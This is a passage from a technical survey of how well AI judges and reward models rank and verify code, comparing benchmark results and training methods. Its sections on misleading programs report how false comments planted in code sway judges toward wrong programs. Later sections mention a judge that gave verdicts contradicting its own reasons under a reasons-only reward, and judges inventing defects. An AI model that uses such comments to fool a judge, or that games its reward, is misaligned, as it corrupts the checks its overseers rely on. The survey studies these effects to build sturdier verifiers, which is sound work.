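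A simple calculation suggests that the five levels add little to a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each program independently, accepting 84% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. It would favor the correct program in 46% of pairs (0.84 × 0.55) and the wrong one in 7% (0.16 × 0.45), and tie in the other 47%. These figures almost exactly match QwQ-32B's results. A stricter judge that accepts 55% of correct programs and 16% of wrong ones would produce the same figures. A scale from 1 to 100 would not help much if the judge accepts both programs as correct.

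Ties don't explain the poor results of the R1 distills. Even with ties split evenly, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 22 points lower than when it judged programs side by side, while Qwen3-14B dropped by fewer than four. When the distill gave two programs different scores, it favored the wrong one 60% of the time. Jiang and colleagues offer no explanation for this.

AceCodeRM-32B also scores programs one at a time, but its scores are continuous and rarely tie. It was right on 57.8% of these pairs. With ties split evenly, it is more accurate than the three R1 distills but less accurate than the other four models in the table. If ties count as mistakes, it is more accurate than all seven, including QwQ-32B (46.1%).

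### Reading a score from token probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities can turn a coarse verdict into a finer score. With an ordinary model, a common method is to ask whether a program is correct and use the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the score. This is harder with a reasoning model because it writes a long chain of thought of unpredictable length before its verdict.

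Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, gets around this by asking the model to end with a short piece of structured text whose "correct" field is either true or false. A program finds that word in the output and looks up the probability *p* the model gave it. The score is *p* if the word is "true" and 1 − *p* if it is "false". Two answers marked "true" might then score 0.97 and 0.88 instead of tying, while a "false" with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.2. If neither word appears, the answer gets −0.5, which is lower than any score computed from *p*.

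Anjum tested the method with the smallest R1 distill (1.5 billion parameters) on 400 questions from Spider, a benchmark for turning plain-English questions into SQL database queries. The distill scored candidate queries, and the highest-scoring one became the answer. In a second version, the system first discarded any query that failed to run.

| Measure (%) | Soft score | True or false only |
|---|---|---|
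| Correct query scored higher, all queries | 51.3 | 34.5 |
| Correct query scored higher, with the run check | 78.5 | 69.4 |
| Top-ranked query correct, all queries | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| Top-ranked query correct, with the run check | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Questions answered correctly, all queries | 56.0 | 55.2 |
| Questions answered correctly, with the run check | 58.3 | 58.0 |

The gains in the first two rows are large only because a tie counts as a miss. Breaking ties at random would also have raised the figures, and 51.3% is about what guessing would achieve. The top-ranked query was correct slightly less often with soft scores than without them. In the full system, where models generated new queries and the distilled model chose among them, soft scores added at most three correct answers out of 400.

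One reason may be that the model has usually reached a verdict in its reasoning before it writes "true" or "false". The probability of that word then mostly reflects how well it fits that verdict, and is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

The comparison with other models is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Anjum compared the distill with five non-reasoning models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, but with no other reasoning model and no reward model. In the full system, the distill answered 56.0% of questions correctly and CodeLlama-13B answered 54.0%, a difference of eight questions. With the run check, the distill tied with both CodeLlama-13B and CodeLlama-7B. CodeLlama-13B gave the correct query of a pair the higher score more often than the distill did, with or without the check.

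The paper's most striking result is an F1 87% higher than CodeLlama-7B's (69.3 against 37.1). F1 measures how well a model sorts queries into correct and incorrect ones. But all five non-reasoning models had the same F1, 37.09, with or without the run check, as they would if each put every query in the same class. Their probabilities of "Yes" probably all fell on one side of the cut-off, so the 87% gap reflects the cut-off more than the models' ability to tell good queries from bad ones.

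The method also needs a token limit high enough for the model to finish. With a limit of 256 tokens, more than 94% of the outputs had no usable verdict. Accuracy peaked at around 1,024 tokens, and doubling the limit added less than 0.4%. Describing the database's tables in the prompt raised the failure rate from 6.1% to 19.2%. Failures matter because they receive the default score of −0.5, which ranks a correct query with an unfinished verdict below every query that the model rejected.

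Some commercial providers restrict access to token probabilities, so the method isn't always possible. Anjum points out that their users can rely on the plain verdict, because the difference in the full system is small.

### A benchmark with five criteria

Most tests of code verifiers use Python puzzles and measure only correctness. Alongside their Themis-RM reward models, Paul and colleagues released Themis-CodeRewardBench, which has 8,866 pairs of programs in eight languages. About 54% of the pairs test functional correctness, and the rest test speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Developers' changes on GitHub supplied 39% of the pairs, and the team also drew on existing datasets.

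Each model scored the two programs separately, and the table shows how often it gave the better program the higher score.

| Model | Kind | Correctness (%) | Speed (%) | Memory (%) | Readability (%) | Security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of pairs* | | 4,778 | 1,309 | 289 | 1,499 | 991 |
| Themis-RM-14B | scalar, code | 92.7 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| CodeScaler-8B | scalar, code | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
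| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | scalar, general | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | scalar, code | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | scalar, code | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Nemotron-32B-GenRM | writes text | 79.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| R3-14B | reasoning reward model | 56.8 | 41.8 | 31.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 |
| R3-14B, if every miss were a tie worth half | | 78.4 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 65.1 |

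R3-14B, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trails Themis-RM-14B by 36 points on correctness, 44 on speed, 63 on memory, 62 on readability and 65 on security. Paul and colleagues attribute such results partly to the low resolution of scores written as text.

They don't state how they counted ties, but they very probably counted them as misses. LMUnit, a text-writing model with 72 billion parameters, scored 6.9% on memory. If ties had earned half credit, LMUnit would have had to score the worse program higher in at least 86% of those pairs, which is far less plausible. By contrast, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a page of results from a general reward-model benchmark, lists ties as fractional scores such as 0.5 and 0.25.

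The last row of the table shows how R3-14B would score if all its misses were ties, the most favorable assumption for it. It would still trail Themis-RM-14B on every criterion and Skywork-Reward-V2 on every criterion except speed. Ties can therefore explain much of R3's deficit, but not all of it.

Reward models that generate text don't all score as poorly as R3. Nemotron-32B-GenRM also generates text, and it scored above 50% on every criterion and beat AceCodeRM-32B on all five. The tables contain only reward models, so they don't show how DeepSeek-R1, its distills or any newer general reasoning model would do.

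### Speed, memory, readability and security

Apart from Themis-RM, even the good scalar models are much weaker on these four criteria than on correctness. CodeScaler-8B matches Skywork-Reward-V2 on correctness, but each is right on fewer than 65% of the speed pairs, where recognizing that both programs are correct isn't enough to tell which runs faster.

Paul and colleagues trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of pair each, to test how far skill on one criterion carries over to the others. The version trained only on correctness scored 90.3% on correctness, 75.6% on security and 70.1% on memory, but 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on speed. The version trained only on speed scored 82.7% on speed and 74.9% on correctness. The full model beat each version even on the criterion that version was trained on, so training on the different kinds of pair together seems to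 help with each criterion.

Some of Themis-RM's lead comes from training on data similar to the GitHub pairs and to two of the four sources of speed pairs, Pie4Perf and ECCO. The remaining sources are a better test of how it handles less familiar code.

| Source | Pairs | Themis-RM-14B (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (%) | R3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: model-written programs (EvalPerf) | 212 | 85.9 | 70.8 | 53.8 |
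| Memory: changes checked by people (NoFunEval) | 37 | 91.9 | 67.6 | 16.2 |
| Readability: fixes checked by an analysis tool (NoFunEval) | 128 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 22.7 |
| Security: fixes written by language models (CodePrefBench) | 173 | 96.5 | 65.9 | 25.4 |

Themis-RM keeps a clear lead on speed, security and memory, though the memory result rests on only 37 pairs. On readability, its lead over Skywork-Reward-V2 shrinks to six points, which could be chance with 128 pairs. Themis-RM-14B scored 89.8% on the 1,371 readability pairs from GitHub. Its lower score on the 128 pairs based on CodeQL, an analysis tool, suggests that it learned what developers' tidying changes tend to look like, and that this is only loosely related to the faults CodeQL reports. A general-purpose model with only 1.8 billion parameters scored 67.2% on the CodeQL pairs, higher than Themis-RM.

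### Longer lists and misleading programs

Coarse scores should matter even more in a long list. If a judge gives 40 programs whole-number scores from 1 to 5, at least eight must share a score. Paul and colleagues tested scalar reward models on 40 solutions per contest problem in each of three languages, and ran all the solutions to find the true order. They measured how well each model placed fully correct programs in its top ten (Hits@10) and how closely its ranking of all 40 followed the true order.

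The models were also tested on pairs of programs from the *Aletheia* project containing tricks meant to fool a judge. These are the results for Python.

| Model | Hits@10 (%) | Rank correlation | Accuracy on misleading pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 97.4 | 0.50 | 83.0 |
| Themis-RM-14B | 96.8 | 0.46 | 79.3 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 96.4 | 0.44 | 75.4 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 96.3 | 0.44 | 74.5 |
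| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 91.4 | 0.39 | 57.7 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 35.5 | −0.01 | 63.0 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 22.3 | 0.34 | 64.8 |

Themis-RM-8B, trained on five criteria, ranks contest solutions about as well as CodeScaler-8B, trained on correctness alone, so the broader training didn't clearly help, but it did no harm. Even the best models reached a correlation of only about 0.5, so a model can put correct programs near the top and still get much of the remaining order wrong.

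AceCodeRM did very badly. AceCodeRM-32B ranked a given correct program in its top ten of 40 no more often than chance would, which is 25% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the gains its developers reported when it chose among 16 programs, though they used easier benchmarks and programs written by a different model.

Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked contest solutions nearly as well as the code models did, but the tricks in the misleading pairs brought it close to chance. Such tricks evidently work on scalar models as well as on judges. Size alone doesn't prevent this, since NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 55.9%. Within the Themis-RM family, however, larger models resisted the tricks much better, with scores rising from 53.1% for the smallest to 83.0% for the largest.

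R3 and the other text-writing models were not part of either test.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In CodeJudgeBench, reasoning models easily beat AceCodeRM when they compared programs side by side, but in Themis-CodeRewardBench a reasoning reward model lost to AceCodeRM by a wide margin. These results are compatible because the benchmarks use different judging methods, code and models.

Whether a reasoning model compares two programs or scores each one singly has a large effect on its results. On CodeJudgeBench's code-generation pairs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B beats AceCodeRM-32B by 9 points when it is given both programs together, but loses by 13 when it scores them singly and ties get half credit. QwQ-32B's lead only shrinks from 19 points to 12. So a good enough reasoning model can beat AceCodeRM even with single scoring, which suits a scalar model, provided that ties get half credit.

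The code being judged affects accuracy at least as much. AceCodeRM-7B was right on 54.0% of CodeJudgeBench's code-generation pairs but 82.5% of Themis-CodeRewardBench's correctness pairs. The wrong programs in CodeJudgeBench are failed attempts by strong models, and some are nearly correct. Those in Themis-CodeRewardBench are mostly people's contest submissions, programs with planted bugs and old versions of files.

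| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Themis-RM-14B (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (%) | AceCodeRM-7B (%) | R3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 628 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 87.1 |
| LeetCode bug fixes | 724 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 73.5 |
| Other contest repairs | 2,430 | 90.7 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 53.4 |
| GitHub bug fixes | 825 | 91.0 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 27.8 |
| Programs that pass most tests | 37 | 73.0 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 56.8 |

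R3-14B does well on planted bugs and very badly on GitHub changes, where the two versions of a file may be almost identical and a tie is likely. It beats Skywork-Reward-V2 only in the last row, on programs that pass most of their tests but not all. These pairs are the most like CodeJudgeBench's, so CodeJudgeBench might be hard for scalar models too. But 37 pairs are too few to be sure, and Themis-RM-14B did better than R3 on them.

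Finally, each benchmark lacks the other's strongest models. One represents reasoning models with R3, which is weaker than QwQ-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other represents scalar models with AceCodeRM, which is weaker than Skywork-Reward-V2 and Themis-RM. The results favor a scalar model trained on varied code for scoring single programs from real projects, and a strong reasoning model for comparing subtle contest solutions. It is still unknown which would do better if both scored the same contest programs.

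### What developers choose

Themis-CodeRewardBench treats a developer's change as evidence that the new code is better. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses choices that developers made between two models' suggestions while they worked. The choices came from three settings, each with about 500 pairs: code completions offered in an editor, edits that developers requested to code they had highlighted, and chatbot answers to programming questions.

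The team tested 13 judges, including the full DeepSeek-R1. Each language model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. In the table, the first figure in each cell covers only the pairs on which the judge made the same choice both times. The second covers all pairs, evidently with changed verdicts counted as mistakes, since many are far below 50%. The scalar model has only one figure because order doesn't affect it.

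| Judge | Completions (%) | Edits (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 / 41.0 | 52.0 / 28.6 | 65.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 / 54.2 | 53.4 / 40.8 | 62.3 / 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (trained judge) | 63.3 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 32.0 | 61.9 / 51.6 |
| Atla Selene 1, 70B (trained judge) | 62.0 / 46.0 | 54.4 / 30.4 | 67.4 / 24.4 |
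| GRM-Gemma-2B (scalar reward model) | 60.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 |

Even the best judge in each setting was only 6 to 18 points above chance on its consistent verdicts. R1 was about as good as GPT-5 by that measure but much less consistent. It gave consistent verdicts on only 62% of the completions, 55% of the edits and 70% of the chat answers (its second figure divided by its first), compared with between 76% and 86% for GPT-5.

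Mittal and colleagues describe reward models as consistently weaker, but this again depends on the scoring. On completions, the two-billion-parameter GRM had the highest overall accuracy of all 13 judges. If each of R1's changed verdicts earned half credit, R1 would score about 60% on completions, 51% on edits and 61% on chat. That would put it level with GRM on completions and five to seven points ahead on edits and chat. GRM is a small general-purpose model, and the study included no scalar model trained on code, such as Themis-RM or CodeScaler, which might do better.

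Developers don't always agree with one another either. On 30 examples from each setting, a majority of other annotators agreed with the original developer 83% of the time on completions, 67% on edits and 70% on chat. No judge could be expected to agree with the original developer close to 100% of the time, though samples of 30 give only a rough estimate of the highest achievable rate.

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, the team listed qualities such as clarity and error handling, partly by hand and partly with a language model. A model then marked which program in each pair was better on each quality. The team used these marks to fit one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, then compared the weight each quality received. Eight weights differed significantly between developers and judges.

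When choosing completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code's logic matched the task, and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. They undervalued clarity in edits too. For a function that works on a list of stock prices, for example, the developer picked the version that spelled out the starting case, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts picked the more compact one. In chat, judges favored longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and gave more weight to details specific to their problem.

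A developer who accepts a completion may not have tested it, so acceptance is weak evidence that the code is correct and better evidence that people find it useful. A judge trained or prompted to look for bugs may measure something other than usefulness.

### Ranking is easier than scoring

A judge can put programs in the right order and still give them the wrong scores. Suppose five programs deserve 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a judge gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its ranking is perfect, but a user who accepts only programs that score 5 would reject the one that is ready to use.

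Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, found a bias of this kind. They first gave each score a concrete meaning, based on the work a program still needs:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ready to use |
| 4 | Works, but its style needs small changes |
| 3 | Works, but needs major restructuring |
| 2 | Needs a small fix to work |
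| 1 | Needs a major fix to work |
| 0 | Easier to rewrite |

Language models produced programs for the different levels by damaging good ones according to 45 rules, such as replacing clear names with single letters or removing a recursive function's stopping condition. Tests checked whether each result still worked, and an experienced programmer reviewed the scores, leaving 73% unchanged. The lowest level consisted of programs paired with unrelated tasks.

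Two language models then scored the programs by three methods. In the first, the model follows a few set steps and then gives a score. In the second, it lists faults before scoring. In the third, agents gather evidence with tools and can run the code. The table leaves out the programs that deserve 0, which are easy to spot. It gives Spearman's rho, which measures agreement on the ranking, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the scores themselves (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

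| Judge and method | Spearman's rho | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score (true average 2.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, set steps | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, faults first | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, agents with tools | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, set steps | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, faults first | 0.33 | −0.09 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents with tools | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.74 |

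Every combination ranked programs better than it scored them, and every one scored too harshly, with average scores 20% to 53% too low. More elaborate methods made DeepSeek harsher, even though the agents improved how it ranked programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful encourages them to point out defects, including ones that aren't there. They didn't test that explanation, but it fits the results of the second method, in which the model identifies faults before giving a score.

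A user with some labeled programs can correct a constant bias by shifting the scores or choosing a lower cut-off. A scalar reward model needs the same adjustment because its scores have no fixed zero. But neither adjustment can correct a wrong ranking, and a correlation of 0.4 leaves many programs misranked.

The judges were also much better at telling whether a program worked than at making finer distinctions. Wang and colleagues scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Judges using the simplest method scored 0.35 to 0.40 at telling whether a program worked, and the tool-using agents scored about a fifth higher. The judges scored only 0.05 to 0.15 at telling polished programs from working but untidy ones, and none exceeded 0.10 at telling whether a program needed major or minor changes.

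Simple formulas that measure a program's similarity to a reference solution did better on polish, at 0.25 to 0.33. But the untidy programs were good ones that had been edited, which made them less similar to the reference and gave the formulas an advantage over the judges. The formulas also can't be used without a reference solution.

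## Distilled models trained to verify code

DeepSeek did not train its R1 distills specifically to judge programs, which may explain some of their weak results as judges. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained distills of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Averaged over four test sets, the best 14B verifier was right on 80.5% of lists and the best 1.5B verifier on 44.3%, while guessing gives 32.1%. The 14B verifier needed long chains of thought to reach that accuracy, and its training cost about $29,000.

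### Lists with one correct program

The programs are solutions to contest problems from CodeContests+, which supplies about 25 synthetic tests per problem. Every label depends on those tests, so the team kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of correct human submissions and rejected more than 90% of incorrect ones. Eight language models then wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and the team ran every solution.

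As in CodeJudgeBench, each list contains programs by a single model. Exactly one program passes every test, and the others have different pass rates. In the 50,000 training lists, the programs come from the four smaller models, and the best wrong program passes at most half the tests. The lists cover 1,247 problems according to the paper and 3,574 according to the model card from INSAIT, the institute in Sofia that released the verifiers.

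None of the test problems appear in training. Of the four test sets, one resembles the training lists, and each of the others changes one thing. One has programs written by larger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, another has wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests, and the last adds misleading comments to the programs.

### One step of training

The full training method uses GRPO. At each step, the model receives 64 lists and writes 16 answers to each, reasoning for up to 16,000 tokens before it names a program. An answer earns 1 for naming the correct program, 0 for naming another, and −1 for breaking the required format.

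GRPO then turns the rewards for each list into advantages. If four of the 16 answers are right and the other 12 name wrong programs, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With 12 right answers, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. The rarer a result is for a list, whether right or wrong, the more it counts. Training lasts 781 steps, enough to see each list about once.

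Lucky guesses are rewarded less often when a verifier trains on longer lists of programs, which seems to help. A 7B verifier trained on lists was right on 80.0% of test pairs, compared with 77.2% for one trained on pairs. Two versions that had to score every program out of 10 reached 77.4% and 78.2%.

### Near-correct programs and misleading comments

The table shows how often the verifiers trained with the full method picked the correct program.

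| Test set | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training lists | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Programs by larger models | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Near-correct wrong programs | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| Misleading comments | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |
| Average | 44.3 | 65.0 | 80.5 |
| Guessing | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

Near-correct programs are the hardest for verifiers of every size, and the 14B verifier's score drops 21 points on them. Part of that drop comes from the 9.6% of its answers on this set that lacked a valid choice, perhaps because it ran out of tokens, and so count as mistakes. When it made a valid choice, it was right about 74% of the time.

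The training lists contain no near-correct programs, so adding some is an obvious remedy. The team tried this by training 1.5B models on a mixture of all four kinds of list. The paper describes small gains for most training methods, but the full method's scores fell to 39.1% on near-correct programs and 34.1% on misleading comments. A larger model might make better use of the mixture.

To find misleading comments, the team tried 12 kinds of edit on untrained distilled models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When an edit changed verdicts, they calculated the share of those changes that favored the wrong program. A share of 0.5 means the edit only added noise.

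| Edit | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment calls the correct program incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Comment calls a wrong program the contest's reference solution | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Comment reports a false error in the correct program | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Obscure names in the correct program | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Correct program compressed to be hard to read | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

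False claims misled the models much more effectively than making the code hard to read, and they pushed the larger distilled models toward the wrong program more consistently than the smaller ones. The larger models aren't necessarily easier to fool, because the measure doesn't include how often a model changes its verdict.

The team built the misleading test set from the six most effective edits, all of them comments. The trained 14B verifier scored only four points lower on this set than on the unedited lists, even though its training data contained no such edits. The 7B verifier scored ten points lower. The 14B verifier evidently bases most of its verdicts on the code itself.

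### What reasoning, wrong answers and fresh answers contribute

The team also trained verifiers with parts of the method removed. Each table cell below gives the average accuracy in percent, followed by Kendall's tau for the whole ranking.

| Training method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 16,000 tokens | 44.3 / 0.19 | 65.0 / 0.41 | 80.5 / 0.52 |
| Full method, 8,000 tokens | 42.5 / 0.15 | 56.8 / 0.28 | 69.0 / 0.40 |
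| Full method, 4,000 tokens | 37.8 / 0.10 | 51.3 / 0.27 | 62.7 / 0.35 |
| No long reasoning | 35.4 / 0.08 | 50.1 / 0.26 | 54.3 / 0.29 |
| Right answers only (RAFT) | 32.3 / 0.12 | 52.7 / 0.29 | 67.2 / 0.41 |
| New answers every fourth update | 39.0 / 0.11 | 55.5 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0.42 |
| Fixed set of answers (DPO) | 21.1 / 0.13 | 55.9 / 0.29 | 73.9 / 0.41 |

Long reasoning helps larger models more, adding 9 points at 1.5B, 15 at 7B and 26 at 14B. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the two smaller models gain only one or two points from it. Without long reasoning, going from 7B to 14B adds just four points, so a larger model seems to need it to benefit much from its size. The verifiers without long reasoning started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models instead of R1 distills, so some of the gap may come from other things the distills learned from R1.

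RAFT trains the model to imitate its own right answers and ignores the wrong ones. This lowered the score by 12 or 13 points at every model size. It also made the larger models unstable, because easy lists produce most of the right answers and the models overfit to them, so the team had to limit RAFT to five right answers per list. Without that limit, the 14B verifier reached only 51.2%. On near-correct programs, however, the limited version was less than two points behind the full method.

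Training on fresh answers matters most for the smallest model. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers collected in advance, made the 1.5B verifier perform worse than guessing. Only 43% of its answers contained a valid verdict, because it often kept writing without finishing. Its tau of 0.13 looks respectable only because the calculation treats a missing verdict as a tie.

Some of these results depend on the starting model. With the full method, the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model family from late 2025, reached an average accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for the 7B R1 distill. Long reasoning again made the biggest difference, and without it the Olmo verifier reached 57.3%. On near-correct programs, the Olmo verifier scored 67.7%, slightly more than the 14B distill. A verifier trained now would probably do better starting from a newer model than from an R1 distill.

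### How much the training adds

The untrained 1.5B distill earned credit on only about 1% of its answers, far less than guessing would earn, so it must rarely have given a valid verdict. A good part of its improvement to 44.3% may therefore come from learning to finish its answers and state a choice in the right format. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that the untrained 7B and 14B distills started out higher but do not report their accuracy, so the gain from training is unknown at the sizes where the verifiers are most useful.

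Themis-CodeRewardBench tests the verifiers on other code and other criteria. The 14B verifier chose the better program in 85.3% of pairs, the 7B in 70.3% and the 1.5B in 57.9%. Pooled across criteria, the results from Paul and colleagues give about 80% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and about 91% for Themis-RM-14B. The 14B reasoning model, trained only on contest programs, thus beat a good general-purpose scalar model, but not one trained on data similar to the benchmark's.

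The reasoning reward model R3-14B reached only about 45%, but it scored programs one at a time, while the Aletheia verifiers were trained to compare them directly. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Choosing among 16 programs

In a more realistic evaluation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and the verifiers picked one per problem. Picking at random solves 15.6% of the problems. Picking a program that passes the true tests solves 26.2%, which is the maximum because the other problems have no correct candidate.

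| Training method | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 16,000 tokens | 19.9 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Fixed set of answers (DPO) | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| No long reasoning | 16.6 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

The best verifier picked a correct program for 262 of the 276 problems that had one, achieving 87% of the gain over random selection that the true tests would have brought. A random pick would have been right on about 165 of them, so many of these problems must have had plenty of correct candidates. A pool with a single correct program and several near misses would be a harder test.

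Each percentage has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. But every verifier chose from the same candidates, so the team could compare them problem by problem, and they found a statistically significant difference in 37 pairs of verifiers. Kendall's tau on the Aletheia lists predicted the better verifier in all 37 pairs, accuracy on the lists in 35, and the overall score on Themis-CodeRewardBench in 29. The lists are therefore a good guide to how well a verifier selects contest programs. All the verifiers came from the same project, so the test can't show whether a scalar reward model would have chosen as well.

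Taking the majority verdict from eight answers raised the 7B verifier's accuracy on pairs from 80.0% to 83.0%. A single answer from a verifier trained with the full method still beat a majority vote of eight from one trained with RAFT.

### Training cost and the cheaper recipe

The full method is expensive because every step needs 1,024 new chains of thought, or up to 16 million tokens. Each step costs $7.81 for the 1.5B model, $15.10 for the 7B and $36.99 for the 14B. All 781 steps cost about $6,100, $11,800 and $28,900, respectively.

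DPO (direct preference optimization) avoids generating new answers during training. The team sampled 100 answers to each training list from the untrained distills. They then formed pairs, each with one answer that names the correct program and one that doesn't. They took the wrong answers equally from the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, so that each model would see mistakes similar to its own. Training minimizes this loss:

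Loss = −log σ(β [log(*p*(right) / *p*₀(right)) − log(*p*(wrong) / *p*₀(wrong))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, *p*₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the change in an answer's log-probability in place of a score. If training has raised the log-probability of the right answer by 2 and lowered that of the wrong one by 3, the term in brackets is 5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start.

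At 14B, DPO costs $7.09 per step, or about $5,500 in total, which is less than the full method costs at 1.5B. Average accuracy drops by 6.6 points, though DPO did at least as well as the full method on near-correct programs and was only one point behind on LiveCodeBench. The larger loss is in ranking, where tau falls from 0.52 to 0.41. The full method may therefore be worth its price when the full ranking matters, as it does in training, or when the programs may contain misleading comments. For a smaller budget, Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend the 7B verifier without long reasoning. The answers for DPO need to be collected only once, so a team that trains several verifiers can spread the cost across them.

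### Rewarding sound reasons

These recipes all check only the final choice, so a verifier that picks the right program for a bad reason gets full credit. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how often judges do this and designed a reward to discourage it. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, in which people compared two answers to a request, sometimes about code, and explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, such as "the answer exceeds the length limit". Each judge listed its own reasons, and another language model matched them one-to-one with the human points. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of human points that it also gave.

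OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, people preferred an answer partly because the other broke a 100-character limit. o3's reasons included the broken limit, while o3-mini's favored the better answer for its emoji and for a heading that mentioned the limit. Even the best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points people had made.

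The new reward multiplies the verdict's score, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons called average precision:

reward = verdict × (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human points)

Precision here is the share of the judge's reasons so far that match a human point. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match. The precisions at those matches are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the reward for a right verdict is 2.75 / 4 = 0.69. If the three matches came last, the reward would be 0.36. This favors putting the most important reasons first. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the reasons. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

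Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using either this combined reward or one for the verdict alone. During training, the models reached correct verdicts about equally often under both rewards, but verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that merely praised one answer, without comparing it to the other, rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to almost zero under the combined reward.

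The combined reward also improved accuracy on the coding parts of two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of answers to test whether style misleads a judge. Wang and colleagues took the results in the first two rows of the table from other studies.

| Judge | RM-Bench code (%) | JudgeBench code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025), prompted | 51.0 | 92.9 |
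| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scalar | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 84.4 | 95.2 |

The RM-Bench gains are modest, at three and four points. The JudgeBench gains are larger in percentage points, but its coding part has only 42 pairs, so the smaller model judged only two more pairs correctly and the larger one eight more.

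R1 was right on 39 of the 42 JudgeBench pairs but close to guessing on RM-Bench, where formatting may have misled it. Training on code verdicts seems to help a good deal with such pairs. The 14B Aletheia verifier scored 80.8% on RM-Bench's code, while RM-R1-14B, which started from the same distill but learned mostly from general preferences, scored 69.5%. These figures come from separate studies that may have prompted and scored the models differently, but they suggest that a small distill trained on code verdicts can judge such pairs better than the full R1.

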